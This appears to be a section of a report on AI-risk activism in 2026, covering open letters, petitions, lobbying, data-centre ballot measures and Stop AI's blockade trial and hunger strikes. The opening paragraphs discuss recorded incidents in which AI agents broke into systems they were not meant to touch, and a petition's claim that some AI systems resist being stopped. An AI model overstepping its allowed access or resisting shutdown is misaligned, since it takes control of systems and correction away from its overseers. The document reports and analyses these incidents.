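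The security experts Hall interviewed wanted people to look at the recorded incidents. Artem Dinaburg, chief research scientist at the security company Trail of Bits, said these had generally been security failures. He said alignment looked much harder than his own work, though he didn't call it a false problem. If the immediate danger is agents getting into systems they shouldn't touch, he said, better security is the more achievable place to start. People have decades of practice at keeping intruders out of computers.

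Nidhi Aggarwal of HackerOne, another security company, was less reassuring about that practice. Defenders developed it against human attackers, who get tired. She thought 10,000 agents working together without stopping would eventually find a way in. Trail of Bits, HackerOne and Anthropic had all signed OpenAI's August open letter calling for joint work on defence, so the experts were not telling the companies to carry on as before.

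The protesters' case for a pause depends largely on whether the incidents were failures of security or of alignment. If security was at fault, companies can isolate tests properly and have someone inspect them while still building stronger models. If the models' own judgement was at fault, better security will help only until a model is good enough to get past it, which is a reason for a pause. Anthropic's second account of its incidents supports both views, because either proper isolation or better judgement by the models would have prevented the break-ins. The account at least weakens the claim that these were purely ordinary computer-security problems.

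### How governments and companies responded

By 12 September, four days after Coxon's thread, more than 70 British parliamentarians were pressing the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support international safeguards on superintelligence, as IBTimes UK's *Burnham Urged To Back Kill Switch for Superintelligent AI* (2026) reported. Four days is very little time to persuade 70 politicians, so it's much more likely that most of them already held this view and that Coxon gave them an occasion to press it. That is some evidence that preparing in advance helps, though it may be stronger evidence for private briefings than for marches.

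On 15 September Louise Haigh, Burnham's deputy, told the annual congress of Britain's trade unions that the government should "heed the warnings" of those developing AI and was ready to work with other countries. She was responding to the insiders, and in the remarks Foot quotes she didn't mention the protesters or a pause. Two days later King Charles met the heads of some of the largest AI companies. He was due to warn them against letting humanity "lose control of our destiny", according to *Musk skips King's AI safety summit with world's biggest tech chiefs* (Koopman, 2026). Such a meeting normally takes more than nine days to arrange, so Coxon probably affected how much attention it got rather than whether it happened.

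In Washington, the president called the whole fear a hoax, while Sanders and Casar proposed a ban on superintelligence. A later section examines polls taken that month on how the American public reacted. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI answered Hall's request for comment on the warnings. Their chief executives supported pacing frontier AI, but the companies give up nothing by this until one of them has to hold back a model.

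Britain still had no AI law when PauseAI marched in November, after two months of alarm. A House of Commons Library report of 14 October, cited by CiudadCCS, found that the country had no legislation specifically about AI and regulated it mainly through existing rules and the regulators of particular industries. The government had accepted that the developers of the most powerful models needed binding controls. Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights had also called for an AI law and an independent regulator, as Anadolu Ajansı noted in its report on the march, but to protect human rights rather than to prevent extinction.

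## Open letters, petitions, lobbying and ballot measures

Far more people have signed a letter or petition about AI risk than have marched about it. Organisers use signatures in two ways. A short list of eminent names lends credibility, because a minister who repeats a Nobel laureate's warning is less likely to look foolish, but it doesn't show that voters care. A mass petition can show that, which matters to anyone who has to win an election, though it isn't evidence that the scientists are right.

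The UK government responds to any petition on the Parliament petitions site that gets 10,000 signatures, and MPs consider debating any that gets 100,000. A petition asking the government to help prevent a dangerous race to superintelligence, open until 20 September 2026, had 63 signatures at one point. Anyone can start a petition, but getting near those thresholds takes a campaign.

### The open letters

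Four texts have received most of the attention. The table's figure of 50,000 signatories is an early count from the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65*.

| Date and organiser | Request | Signatories |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023, Future of Life Institute | That all AI laboratories "immediately pause for at least 6 months" the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | Over 30,000, including Yoshua Bengio, Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak |
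| May 2023, Center for AI Safety | "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", on a level with pandemics and nuclear war | AI scientists and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic |
| September 2025, CeSIA and two other non-profits | An international agreement by the end of 2026 on "red lines", things AI must never do | More than 200 politicians and scientists, ten of them Nobel laureates |
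| October 2025, Future of Life Institute | "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until most scientists agree it is safe and the public strongly supports it | More than 50,000, including Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry and Steve Bannon |

No laboratory paused in 2023. Elon Musk signed the letter calling for a pause, then announced his AI company, xAI, within four months. OpenAI's Sam Altman complained that the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed, and said the company was not yet training GPT-5, which it released in August 2025. Some observers credited the letter with making governments treat AI more urgently. One signatory, the investor Ian Hogarth, soon became chair of the British government's AI taskforce. But ministers had also just seen ChatGPT and GPT-4, which might have alarmed them without the letter.

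The heads of three leading AI companies signed the May statement, probably because it didn't ask them to do anything. Britain announced the Bletchley Park summit eight days after the statement came out, though officials had presumably started planning it earlier. The statement had a clearer effect on ControlAI, which built its pledge for British legislators around the wording. According to *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, only one sitting legislator in the world, the US congressman Ted Lieu, had signed a statement on extinction risk from AI before that campaign began.

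The journalist and Nobel peace laureate Maria Ressa announced the call for red lines at the United Nations General Assembly. The call left governments to choose the lines, but suggested candidates such as autonomous weapons and AI systems that copy themselves. Within days Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science and technology adviser, told the Security Council that the United States would "totally reject" central international control of AI. By early December 2026 governments had not agreed on red lines. In March 2026 Adam Schiff proposed in the US Senate that Anthropic's "red lines" be written into law. Those were limits on the military's use of its models, which the company was disputing with the Pentagon, so the proposal is poor evidence that the call had any influence.

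The Future of Life Institute's October *Statement on Superintelligence* combines well-known signatories with a large number of signatures. According to its web page, it aims to create "common knowledge" of how many experts and public figures oppose a rush to superintelligence. This is close to Fournes's argument about politicians who wait for others to speak first. Because both Bannon and Prince Harry signed, it is also harder to call the worry left-wing or right-wing. The statement doesn't specify who would decide that scientists agree or that the public approves, which probably made it easier for people with different politics to sign.

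Eleven months later, legislators in Washington and London proposed bans on superintelligence. The plan from Senator Sanders's office includes prison terms of up to 20 years, a "corporate death penalty" for companies that break the rules, and a federal agency to supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. The bills share the October statement's aim, but that doesn't show the statement led to them. The British bill's origin is better documented. The law firm Pinsent Masons reports that ControlAI drafted it and the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced it. The press was already covering the bill on 8 September, the day of Coxon's thread, so work on it must have begun before the surge of public interest.

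The best evidence that an open letter changed a company's behaviour concerns a much smaller request. In August 2025 PauseAI UK published a letter to Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, signed by 63 British politicians. They accused the company of breaking its safety commitments, because it had not let the government's AI Security Institute test its model Gemini 2.5 Pro before release. A couple of months after the letter, the institute got early access to Gemini 3 Pro. Google may have intended this anyway. But the politicians were holding it to an existing promise, which is easier than getting a new one. Several of them later spoke in a parliamentary debate on AI safety that PauseAI UK had helped to organise.

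### Mass petitions in 2026

*Say No To Reckless AI* (2026) is the most ambitious petition of 2026. Ekō, an international group that campaigns against corporate abuses, aims to collect a million signatures and deliver them to lawmakers, regulators and technology executives. Signatories call on governments and companies to protect human dignity, creativity, work and relationships, and to hold powerful AI companies accountable. The petition doesn't mention extinction, superintelligence or a pause. Almost anybody uneasy about AI could sign it, so a million signatures would be evidence of unease but would give very little indication of what people want done.

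The page also claims that some of the most powerful AI systems "are explicitly designed to resist being stopped". The usual worry is that a system might resist even though nobody designed it to. If a legislator checks the claim with a company, the company will easily deny it, and the legislator may then doubt the page's other claims.

More specific petitions have drawn far fewer people. Resistbot's *Support the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, started two days after Coxon's thread, had 1,309 signatures at one count. Resistbot sends each signature to Congress as a letter, so the signers also contacted their own representatives. A post with 173 million views would have produced about 17,300 letters if one view in ten thousand had led to one.

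*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) lists organisations as well as people among its supporters, including the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders and Progressive Democrats of America, alongside PauseAI and ControlAI. A union's signature can matter more to a politician than a few thousand names, because the union can write to its members before an election. But the union may not do so, and its leaders may have signed out of concern for jobs.

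### From an email to a pledge

Unlike a petition, lobbying by constituents asks one legislator for something that person can grant. ControlAI has the best-documented campaign, though its own staff do most of the persuading. They began emailing British parliamentarians in December 2024 without knowing any of them. If one agrees to meet, they explain the risk of extinction and ask the politician to sign a short statement. A politician can sign by sending a quick email, according to ControlAI's *Campaign Statement*, and the group puts the names and photographs of willing supporters on its website. It then asks for further support, such as a public comment, a speech in a debate or backing for an amendment.

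By 5 May 2026, about three ControlAI staff had held more than 160 meetings and collected 125 signatures. Just under half of the politicians they met who had not already backed the campaign signed afterwards. Politicians who agree to a meeting about superintelligence are probably more open to the argument than those who ignore the email, so ControlAI can't expect the same rate from the rest of Parliament. Supporters' emails won only a handful of the signatures, about one for every 1,000 to 2,000 emails sent.

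Signing the pledge commits a legislator to very little, because it doesn't mention a pause or a ban and signatories don't promise to vote for anything. It says that Nobel laureates, scientists and company heads have called extinction risk a priority, which a signatory can accept without sharing their view. It also says that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security" and that Britain should deliver on its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful AI systems. Labour made that promise before the 2024 election, so a Labour MP who signs is asking the government to keep its word.

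Some of them have gone much further. Des Browne (2026), a former defence secretary who sits in the House of Lords, has argued for an international prohibition, on the grounds that no state gains from a technology nobody can control. Luciana Berger, a former Labour MP who is also in the Lords, is leading the campaign to have AI recognised as a security threat, according to Ahmed (2026), in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*

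The assessment, whose authors disclose that they belong to a community that works with ControlAI, compares the campaign with eight others and ranks it at or near the top for speed. That ranking depends on which legislators are counted. Of the campaign's 125 legislators, 32 sat in the devolved legislatures and about half of the other 93 were in the Lords, which leaves roughly 46 MPs, or about 35 a year. Zero Hour, a climate campaign, won the support of 192 MPs in five and a half years, also about 35 a year. The People's Pledge, which wanted a referendum on leaving the European Union, won 87 in one year.

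ControlAI started from a weaker position than Zero Hour, because Parliament had already declared a climate emergency when Zero Hour began, whereas superintelligence was new to most politicians. When ControlAI's campaign passed 100 supporters in December 2025, its founder still thought most lawmakers hadn't heard of superintelligence, according to California Insider's *More than 100 UK lawmakers back call for regulations on advanced AI*. But many of the campaign's supporters are peers, which matters to anyone relying on public pressure, since peers have no constituents and never face an election.

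The comparison that most favours a mass movement is Friends of the Earth's Big Ask, which began in 2005. About 200,000 people wrote to their MPs asking for a climate law. A motion in support was signed by 412 MPs, or 64 per cent of the Commons, and the Climate Change Act passed in 2008. Signing such a motion is also a weak commitment, but so many constituents had written that MPs could expect them to notice what they did next. However, most people in Britain already accepted that climate change was a problem, and Friends of the Earth had well over 100 staff.

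ControlAI's supporters have also proposed legislation. In March 2026 Sobel and 11 co-sponsors from three parties tabled an amendment to a cybersecurity bill. The amendment would let the government order a data centre or an AI system to shut down in an emergency likely to cause severe harm to human life, national security or critical infrastructure. It would also require ministers to report on possible causes of such an emergency, including superintelligence. Sobel's separate bill to ban superintelligence is a private member's bill. Pinsent Masons notes that these very rarely become law because they get little parliamentary time and usually lack government support.

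Government support depends on ministers, whom ControlAI has hardly met. Between October 2024 and December 2025, ministers recorded at least 530 meetings about AI with companies and other supporters of the industry, and about one with ControlAI. In the department responsible for AI, Google and DeepMind had 37 such meetings, more than all non-industry groups combined had. The official records leave out many other contacts, so the full imbalance is unknown. Backbenchers can embarrass a government into acting, but they can't do it alone if companies keep telling the government that the measure would drive away investment.

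The group's clearest result outside Britain is in Canada, where its founder, Andrea Miotti, says its work led to a series of parliamentary hearings on AI risk and superintelligence. One staff member met about 100 Canadian lawmakers in nine months. Unlike a signature, a hearing puts expert testimony on the public record, but it doesn't oblige anyone to legislate.

### Volunteers in Brussels and Washington

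PauseAI relies more on volunteers who can speak as constituents. At its Brussels conference in February 2026, it trained organisers for two days before a public event in the European Parliament. Brando Benifei, an MEP who helped write the EU's AI Act, told them the Act's code of practice could be extended to models that companies use internally before releasing them. That gave the volunteers a much easier request than a treaty, since the law already exists. Several have since met their own MEPs.

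PauseAI US ran a similar event in Washington, with a lobbying workshop followed by meetings for at least sixty people. The volunteers were to ask first for a treaty to halt frontier AI and for public recognition of the risk of extinction. If an office wouldn't agree to that, they could ask it to support the AI Risk Evaluation Act. They could also ask members of particular committees to hold a hearing on extinction risk or push for a vote on the Act. Connor Leahy, who runs an AI company and has long warned about the technology, advised them to say "multilateral agreement" rather than "treaty", because in American law a treaty needs the Senate's approval.

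The volunteers mostly met staff. Representative Veronica Escobar of El Paso had planned to see one group herself, but was delayed by a vote and could only come in to say hello. Volunteers without an appointment dropped in, left some material and asked whom to contact later. One participant recognised that their representatives, all Democrats, had little power over committees that Republicans controlled. The participant thought the meetings had gone fairly well but found it hard to be sure, since being friendly to constituents is part of a staffer's job.

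Persistence seems to matter more than the first conversation. One local organiser told the conference that he had contacted his representative's office for weeks before it changed its mind. Volunteers have an advantage over ControlAI's staff here because they live in the district, and an office that ignores them may lose their votes at the next election. But this takes enough volunteers, and in early 2026 PauseAI US had only about 30 local groups for 435 congressional districts.

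### Data centres on the ballot

American voters decided some questions about AI directly on 3 November 2026. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) quotes CNBC's count of 41 local measures on restricting data centres, in 10 states. *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026) found that voters took the restrictive side in 40. They approved 27 measures that limited or opposed data centres, and defeated 13 that would have helped or endorsed them. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a proposal to review certain developments, including data centres.

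The 40 results differ a lot in force. Five were complete bans and twelve were partial, some applying only to large sites. Three towns or cities in Maine adopted moratoriums of just six months, and nine results were only advisory. Mahoney (2026) wrote in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* that everywhere except Harwood, voters either banned construction or halted all planned projects, which overstates what some of these measures do. Still, 31 of the results were binding, while no open letter about AI has produced a binding rule.

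Mahoney reports that 77 per cent of voters across the measures rejected data centre development. The places that voted were unusual, though. More than half of the measures began as citizens' initiatives, which people only organise where many of their neighbours are already angry, and 21 of the 41 measures were in Ohio (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*). But opposition extends beyond those places. Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* found in March 2026 that 71 per cent of Americans would oppose a data centre in their area, compared with 53 per cent for a nuclear power plant.

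Their reasons mostly concern resources, local life and bills, and have little to do with extinction. Jamil Davis, who organises for Black Voters Matter in northern Florida, told Mahoney that people brought up utility bills and data centres almost every time he knocked on a door. When Gallup asked opponents for their reasons in their own words, half mentioned the use of resources, including 18 per cent who named water and 18 per cent who named energy. Another 16 per cent mentioned pollution. About a fifth mentioned local quality of life, and a similar share mentioned bills and other costs. Most of the remaining answers were worries about AI itself.

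Answers to an open question in the University of Virginia's *Data Center Opinion Project* are consistent with this. Opponents' most common words were "water", "resources" and "environment". The results were different when the project listed five considerations, including the development of AI. Close to 80 per cent of both supporters and opponents said they took all five into account. People will agree that AI development matters to them if someone suggests it, but most don't raise it themselves. The open question is therefore a better guide for a campaigner who wants to know what will bring people out to vote.

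Candidates also campaigned on those everyday concerns. Ruddock (2026) reports in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot — and They Lost Everywhere* that James Talarico, who won a Senate seat in Texas, wanted to end a state tax exemption for data centres projected to cost about $3.3 billion. Georgia's next governor, Keisha Lance Bottoms, has called for a pause on building data centres. Ruddock accepts that one issue rarely decides a statewide race, and Democrats gained seats across the country that day for many other reasons.

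The votes show that large numbers of Americans will act on their unease about AI and vote against the industry if the question is on the ballot and the harms would affect their own communities. They also show that restrictions on AI companies can win in Republican-voting places as well as Democratic ones, which should encourage people who fear the issue has become partisan.

But the measures deal with land, electricity, water and money. None of the types Bonatesta lists would limit what a model can do or how companies train it. Data centres also run social media and streaming services. A company that can't build in Piqua, Ohio, can look for another town, so local bans will slow frontier AI only if they become common enough to make sites or power scarce. A developer can also satisfy some of the rules by paying. In Perry, Ohio, large data centres that want certain tax incentives must now give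 the community financial guarantees.

In Jacobin's *An Effective AI Pushback Has to Go Beyond the Local* (2026), the law professor Aziz Huq argues that federal action is blocked for now, but that states and localities can move the country towards it. This could well happen with electricity prices or tax breaks, where the local and national fights are about the same thing. For a pause, campaigners would have to persuade the same voters to care about the AI being developed inside the data centres, and the November results can't show whether they would. A state ballot question about training more capable models, with nobody's water or electricity at stake, would be a much better test.

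## Blockades, hunger strikes and their legal and physical costs

Signing a petition takes almost no effort and lobbying takes mainly time, but a few protesters have gone much further, blocking the doors of AI companies until police removed them or going without food outside. Wynd Kaufmyn, who taught at City College of San Francisco for more than 40 years, explained her reasons in November 2025, in remarks quoted in KQED's *OpenAI Critic Arrested for SF Protest Ahead of Activist Group's Criminal Trial*. She said that she and her two co-defendants from Stop AI believed there was a credible risk of human extinction within one to three years, and she asked her listeners to imagine what they would do if they believed it too.

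### What the sacrifice is for

Stop AI's best-known blockade can't have stopped much work at OpenAI. The group's members chained the front doors of the company's San Francisco headquarters on 22 February 2025, a Saturday, when the offices were closed. Even on a weekday, programmers can work from home, and the computers that train the models are in data centres elsewhere. Protesters at an office door can't destroy an experiment, as activists did when they pulled up GM crops.

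Breaking the law also shows that protesters mean what they say. Guido Reichstadter, who put the chain through the door handles, had left two teenage children in Miami to join the campaign, and said he was away from them because he wanted them to have a future. Jacob Coxon's resignation similarly showed that he was sincere. But a sacrifice is evidence only that a belief is sincere, not that it is true, and street protesters lack Coxon's inside knowledge.

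The defendants also wanted a trial. They readily admitted blocking OpenAI's business and hoped to argue in court that the company was endangering everyone. Unlike a march, a trial has witnesses under oath and twelve jurors who have to listen. Stop AI said this would be the first time anyone had asked "a jury of normal people" about the threat of extinction from AI.

Most people who fear extinction from AI have not joined a blockade or hunger strike. Pho (2026), in *From hunger strikes to human barricades*, describes a gap between how urgent AI safety advocates consider the problem and how open they are to drastic measures. David Krueger, an AI researcher who runs the non-profit Evitable, wants to close that gap. He told Stop AI's supporters that the companies had "put a gun to all of our heads" and urged people to take nonviolent direct action immediately. However, people can believe there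 is an emergency without knowing which response will work. Someone who expects extinction within three years should do whatever reduces the risk most, which could easily be routine lobbying rather than a protest that leads to jail.

### From the chained door to court

SF District Attorney's *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business After Chaining Doors* gives the prosecutors' account of the February blockade. The protesters fastened the door with a chain and a large padlock and sat down in front of it. OpenAI called 911, and police told the protesters that they were on private property but could carry on if they moved a few feet to the public pavement. The protesters refused, and the officers cited them and cut the chain. Because of that offer, the prosecution could present the case as about a blocked door rather than the right to protest.

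The district attorney charged Kaufmyn with four misdemeanours: interfering with a business, trespassing with intent to do so, unlawful assembly and refusing to disperse. Reichstadter and Sam Kirchner, another founder of Stop AI, faced trespassing and other charges over the group's repeated protests, which began in October 2024.

The case made national news in November 2025, when a member of the defence team served Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, with a subpoena to testify at the trial while he was on stage at a San Francisco theatre with the basketball coach Steve Kerr. Reichstadter said that Altman would have to testify that he was "consciously endangering the existence of humanity". Altman's lawyers tried to have the subpoena thrown out. On 21 November Judge Maria Evangelista left that decision to the trial judge, and the court quashed the subpoena the following month, according to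 Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ*.

Kaufmyn still hoped to reissue the subpoena when her trial opened. She often cited Altman's remark that the worst outcome of AI would be "lights out for all of us". But the defence could cite that remark without calling him, so his appearance would probably have brought more publicity than new evidence.

Evangelista issued a warrant for Kirchner, who had missed a hearing and then disappeared. On 4 December police arrested Reichstadter outside OpenAI, where a judge had forbidden him to go after his previous arrest. The county jail was still holding him without bond the next day, when the trial was due to start. The court moved the trial to the end of January, but it didn't begin until mid-2026, when Kaufmyn became the first Stop AI member to stand trial in San Francisco. Reichstadter spoke at her press conference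 the morning the trial began, and Gazetteer SF described him as affiliated with the group, despite reports that he had left it. Gazetteer SF didn't report a verdict in his own case.

### The necessity defence

Kaufmyn's lawyer, Rose Mishaan, planned to argue necessity, a defence that excuses someone for breaking the law to prevent a more serious harm. The textbook example is a hiker who breaks into an empty cabin to survive a blizzard.

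California's standard instructions to juries set out what a defendant has to prove:

- that they acted in an emergency to prevent significant bodily harm or evil to themselves or someone else
- that they had no adequate legal alternative
- that what they did created no greater danger than the one they were trying to avoid
- that they really believed it was necessary, and a reasonable person would have believed so too
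- that they had not substantially contributed to the emergency

The defendant must show that each of these is more likely than not to be true. This is easier than proving them beyond reasonable doubt, but the defence fails if any one is not proved.

Kaufmyn could meet some of these conditions fairly easily. Nobody doubted her sincerity, she had not built the AI, and a padlock on a closed office is a small danger compared with human extinction. It was harder to establish an emergency, because she feared something that might happen within a few years and that many experts think unlikely, whereas a blizzard is already happening.

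It was also hard to argue that the blockade was necessary, because it had no realistic chance of preventing extinction. Protesters usually answer that an action can add to public pressure, which may eventually stop the danger. But courts look for a much more direct connection between the crime and the harm it prevents.

Most protesters fail to meet the condition about legal alternatives. PauseAI's emails, ControlAI's briefings and the data centre ballots are all legal ways of trying to restrain AI companies, and a prosecutor can point to all of them. A defendant may say that these methods are too slow or have failed. In *United States v. Schoon* (1991), a federal appeals court rejected that argument from people who had disrupted a tax office in Arizona over American aid to El Salvador. It held that necessity can never excuse what it called indirect civil disobedience, in which people break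 a law they don't object to, such as trespass law, to protest about something else. One of its reasons was that people can always petition Congress, even if Congress is unlikely to agree. State courts in California don't have to follow that decision, but it shows how strictly judges can apply the condition.

The necessity defence is also hard to use because developing frontier AI is legal. In 1991 a California appeals court refused the defence to anti-abortion protesters who had trespassed at a clinic, because the law doesn't treat a lawful abortion as a harm that people may break the law to prevent. Judges worry that if sincere belief were enough, anyone with strong moral views could lawfully block any business they opposed. Many people who sympathise with Stop AI would not want abortion opponents to have that power.

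For these reasons, judges often rule before trial that there is too little evidence of necessity to put the defence to a jury. The jurors may then hear nothing about why the defendant acted, which defeats the purpose of going to court to publicise a danger. Juries that do hear such arguments sometimes acquit. In 2008 an English jury acquitted six Greenpeace activists who had damaged a power station chimney. They argued that they were protecting other people's property from climate change, a defence related to necessity, and the NASA climate scientist James Hansen testified for them. English courts have since made such defences much harder to use.

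### The verdict

Kaufmyn had a comparable witness in Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor and one of the best-known AI researchers to warn of the dangers, but a jury convicted her on all four counts in June 2026. "It really made me disappointed in humans," she said afterwards, according to Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman*. District attorney Brooke Jenkins said the verdict rejected the idea that protesters could endanger public safety as a means to an end.

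What the verdict reveals about ordinary people's views of AI depends on the judge's instructions to the jurors. ynet's *הראשונה בעולם* (2026), an Israeli report, says they were not convinced that the defendant's fear justified breaking the law, which suggests that they considered the question. But neither the district attorney nor Gazetteer SF mentions an instruction on necessity. Without one, the jurors had to decide only whether she had sat in front of the door and refused to leave. She admitted that, so they could have convicted her even if Russell had fully persuaded them.

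Concerns about free speech then led Judge Michael Begert to dismiss the charge of interfering with a business. On the other counts he gave Kaufmyn 14 days in jail, of which she would serve seven because each day inside counted as two. She also had to pay fines and fees or do 128 hours of community service, and to stay at least 20 yards from OpenAI's headquarters, an order Mishaan planned to challenge. The sentence was far below the one-year maximum and about half the 30 days Kaufmyn had guessed. She began serving it on 14 August, almost 18 months after the blockade.

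### Going without food

A hunger striker can legally sit on a public pavement, so the costs are mostly physical. The tactic works best when the opponent will get the blame if the striker dies. A government is responsible for keeping a hunger striker in its prisons alive, but a company has no such duty to a stranger outside its office. It can wait for the striker to give up or for someone else to call an ambulance.

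In September 2025 Reichstadter began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters in San Francisco. He wanted its chief executive, Dario Amodei, to meet him, acknowledge the existential risk from AI and call for an end to AI development. Amodei didn't respond. Reichstadter ended the strike after 30 days because, he said, his "body was beginning to shut down".

Michaël Trazzi and Denys Sheremet began a hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's London office a few days after Reichstadter started his. Their demand was smaller than his. They wanted the company's head, Demis Hassabis, to promise to stop developing frontier AI if the other leading companies did too. Trazzi nearly fainted and stopped after about a week, and Sheremet stopped after a little over two weeks. Hassabis made no such promise while they were there. Four months later he said he would be open to a conditional pause, but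 there is no sign that the strike was the reason. Trazzi has since taken the same demand to the Stop the AI Race marches.

Someone who drinks water but eats nothing uses up stored sugar within about a day, then lives on fat and increasingly on muscle, including the heart. Dizziness and low blood pressure can come within days, as they did for Trazzi. After a few weeks, a lack of vitamin B1 can cause permanent brain damage. Starting to eat again is also dangerous, because a sudden meal can upset the salts in the blood enough to stop the heart. Ten Irish republican prisoners died on hunger strike in 1981, after 46 to 73 days. Reichstadter's 30-day strike was therefore a serious risk, though people have survived longer ones.

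Elliot Callender, 22, began another hunger strike outside Anthropic on 23 November 2026 and was on his tenth day on 2 December. His main target is recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems design or train stronger successors. His placard says RSI stands for "really stupid idea". He also wants Anthropic to stop training AI and spend at least 80 per cent of its cash and revenue on lobbying for a treaty, according to *A Hunger Strike Against Self-Improving AI Is Happening* (Davis, 2026). Several people joined him in skipping a Thanksgiving meal.

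Unlike Reichstadter, Callender gave the company several ways to end the strike. According to TechSpot's *Hunger strike outside Anthropic HQ enters third day* (2026), he listed eight conditions and said he would stop if the company met any one of them. One was a warning that AI might kill everyone. This was sensible, because a company is more likely to add a warning than to close, and he could then stop without looking defeated. Anthropic had already given investors a similar but milder warning when it prepared to sell its shares.

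Callender said it would be "bad press for Anthropic" if he had to go more than 40 days, and he threatened to move on to OpenAI next (Ferreira, 2026, *Activists enter third day of hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco HQ*). The shortest of the fatal Irish strikes lasted 46 days, so the threat of bad press gets stronger only as he comes closer to serious injury.

### The day Anthropic sold its shares

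Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, in the largest public offering ever, and more than 100 people protested outside its headquarters. *S.F. protesters arrested at Anthropic HQ during IPO day* (Pho, 2026) reports that by 2.30 pm most of the crowd had left and at least four protesters, including Reichstadter, were in handcuffs for blocking the front doors. A police lieutenant told Pho that the four would get a ticket and a court date and then go free, a much lighter immediate consequence than a year earlier, when the jail held Reichstadter without bond.

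Many protesters called for a ban on recursive self-improvement. They could also point out a contradiction, because Anthropic had warned in its own IPO paperwork that advanced AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Coxon was in the crowd, according to KQED's *Four Arrests in San Francisco Protest Outside Anthropic Headquarters After IPO* (2026), and Krueger spoke. Some people there were more worried about a financial bubble.

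Police in New York arrested at least four other people that day for trying to block the door of the Nasdaq building in Times Square, in a separate protest organised by a group called Stop Funding Billionaires. Wilkins (2026), in *Multiple Arrests Reported at Anthropic’s IPO*, says the group feared that pension funds would buy the shares and that teachers and firefighters would pay for the losses. One of those arrested also demanded a freeze on "reckless AI development", but cited military use, surveillance and water rather than extinction. Counting the two groups together would double the apparent number of people willing to face arrest over extinction that day.

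Other groups have begun to occupy AI companies' premises. In August, police removed 13 students from OpenAI's lobbying office in Washington after two hours, according to *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office* (Wilkins, 2026).

### What an organiser risks

There are still few AI protest cases, so Kaufmyn's week in jail doesn't reliably predict what penalty the next protester will get. Climate protest cases give a better idea of how severe the penalties can be.

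| Action | Place | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking Anthropic's doors, November 2026 | San Francisco | Ticket and court date |
| Sitting in front of OpenAI's chained door | San Francisco | Kaufmyn: seven days served, fees or 128 hours' service, order to stay away |
| Returning to OpenAI, allegedly against a court order | San Francisco | Reichstadter: jail without bond |
| Nonviolent climate protest in an art museum | Washington | 18 months for one protester, 60 days for another |
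| Planning climate blockades of a motorway | England | Four to five years, later reduced |
| Hunger strike of 30 days | San Francisco | No legal penalty; Reichstadter's body "beginning to shut down" |

The museum protesters' sentences differed largely because one of them went to trial. e-mc2.gr's *US climate activists condemn 18-month jail term for nonviolent art museum protester* reports that a federal judge sentenced Tim Martin to 18 months after a jury found him guilty. His fellow protester pleaded guilty to a lesser charge and served 60 days, followed by two years of supervision. Stop AI wanted trials for the publicity, but Martin's case shows that going to trial on a federal charge could lead to a much longer sentence than pleading guilty to a lesser one.

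In England, Judge Christopher Hehir sentenced Roger Hallam and four other climate activists to between four and five years in prison for planning to block the M25 motorway. Their group, quoted in Artnet News' *Climate protesters at the National Gallery*, said the judge had allowed them no legal defence and barred any mention of the climate crisis. The Court of Appeal later shortened the sentences. Since 2023 it has also been an offence in England to attach one object to another if this could seriously disrupt an organisation, and chaining an office door could easily qualify. A British blockade like the one at OpenAI could therefore bring a harsher sentence than Kaufmyn's and give the defendants less chance to explain themselves.

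English courts can punish people for planning a protest as well as for carrying it out, and they look closely at how much disruption the planners intended. In *Sentence R v Daniel Knorr and others* (2025), the judge sentenced Just Stop Oil members who had conspired to disrupt an airport. He called their claim that they had expected only minimal delay "plainly dishonest" because the group had talked so openly about targeting a major airport. Organisers have to promise supporters that an action will have an effect, and a court can use that promise against them.

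Protesting is riskier for foreigners. Applicants for American visas must disclose arrests as well as convictions, so a ticket that barely affects a citizen could complicate a foreign researcher's next visa. In Britain, a foreigner sentenced to a year or more in prison normally faces deportation. Many people who work on AI in San Francisco and London are foreign nationals. Kaufmyn, who is retired, also had no employer who might object to a criminal record.

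### What the coverage was worth

Kaufmyn got far more attention for going to jail than for standing trial. About 20 Stop AI members came to her press conference on the morning her trial began, but Gazetteer SF was the only news outlet there. Two months later, IBTimes UK's *'Regain Your Humanity'* (2026) described her as the first person believed to have been jailed over an anti-AI protest. Al Bawaba's *First person jailed for protesting AI is woman aged 69* (2026) covered the story for readers in the Middle East. thenote.app's *The first anti-AI protester to be jailed has a message* reproduces the opening of a Guardian article, which mentions that supporters were calling her the "Rosa Parks of AI risk".

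For a group with so few members, coverage in several countries was worth a week in jail. But much of the interest came from her being the first, which nobody else can repeat. Coverage of the blockade had also focused more on her age and courage than on how AI might cause extinction. When Democracy Now! broadcast her from jail, she talked about surveillance, job losses and suicides as well as the risk to humanity, and said company heads didn't care because they expected to be "uploaded and made immortal". Listeners who had never heard the argument for extinction risk would have learned little about it from the broadcast.

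The reports from 19 November suggest that arrests can also draw attention away from the message. Both KQED and Mission Local, the San Francisco outlet that Pho writes for, put the arrests in their headlines. The news agency AFP's report of the same protest, published by Digital Journal as *'We don't want to die'* (2026), led with the protesters' fears. Three headlines are too few to settle this. But the share sale would have attracted reporters anyway, so the hundred other protesters could have got most of the coverage without four people accepting court dates.

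None of this coverage shows whether readers became more worried about AI or more willing to support a pause. No published poll has tested whether AI blockades have a radical flank effect, meaning that they raise or lower support for more moderate groups.

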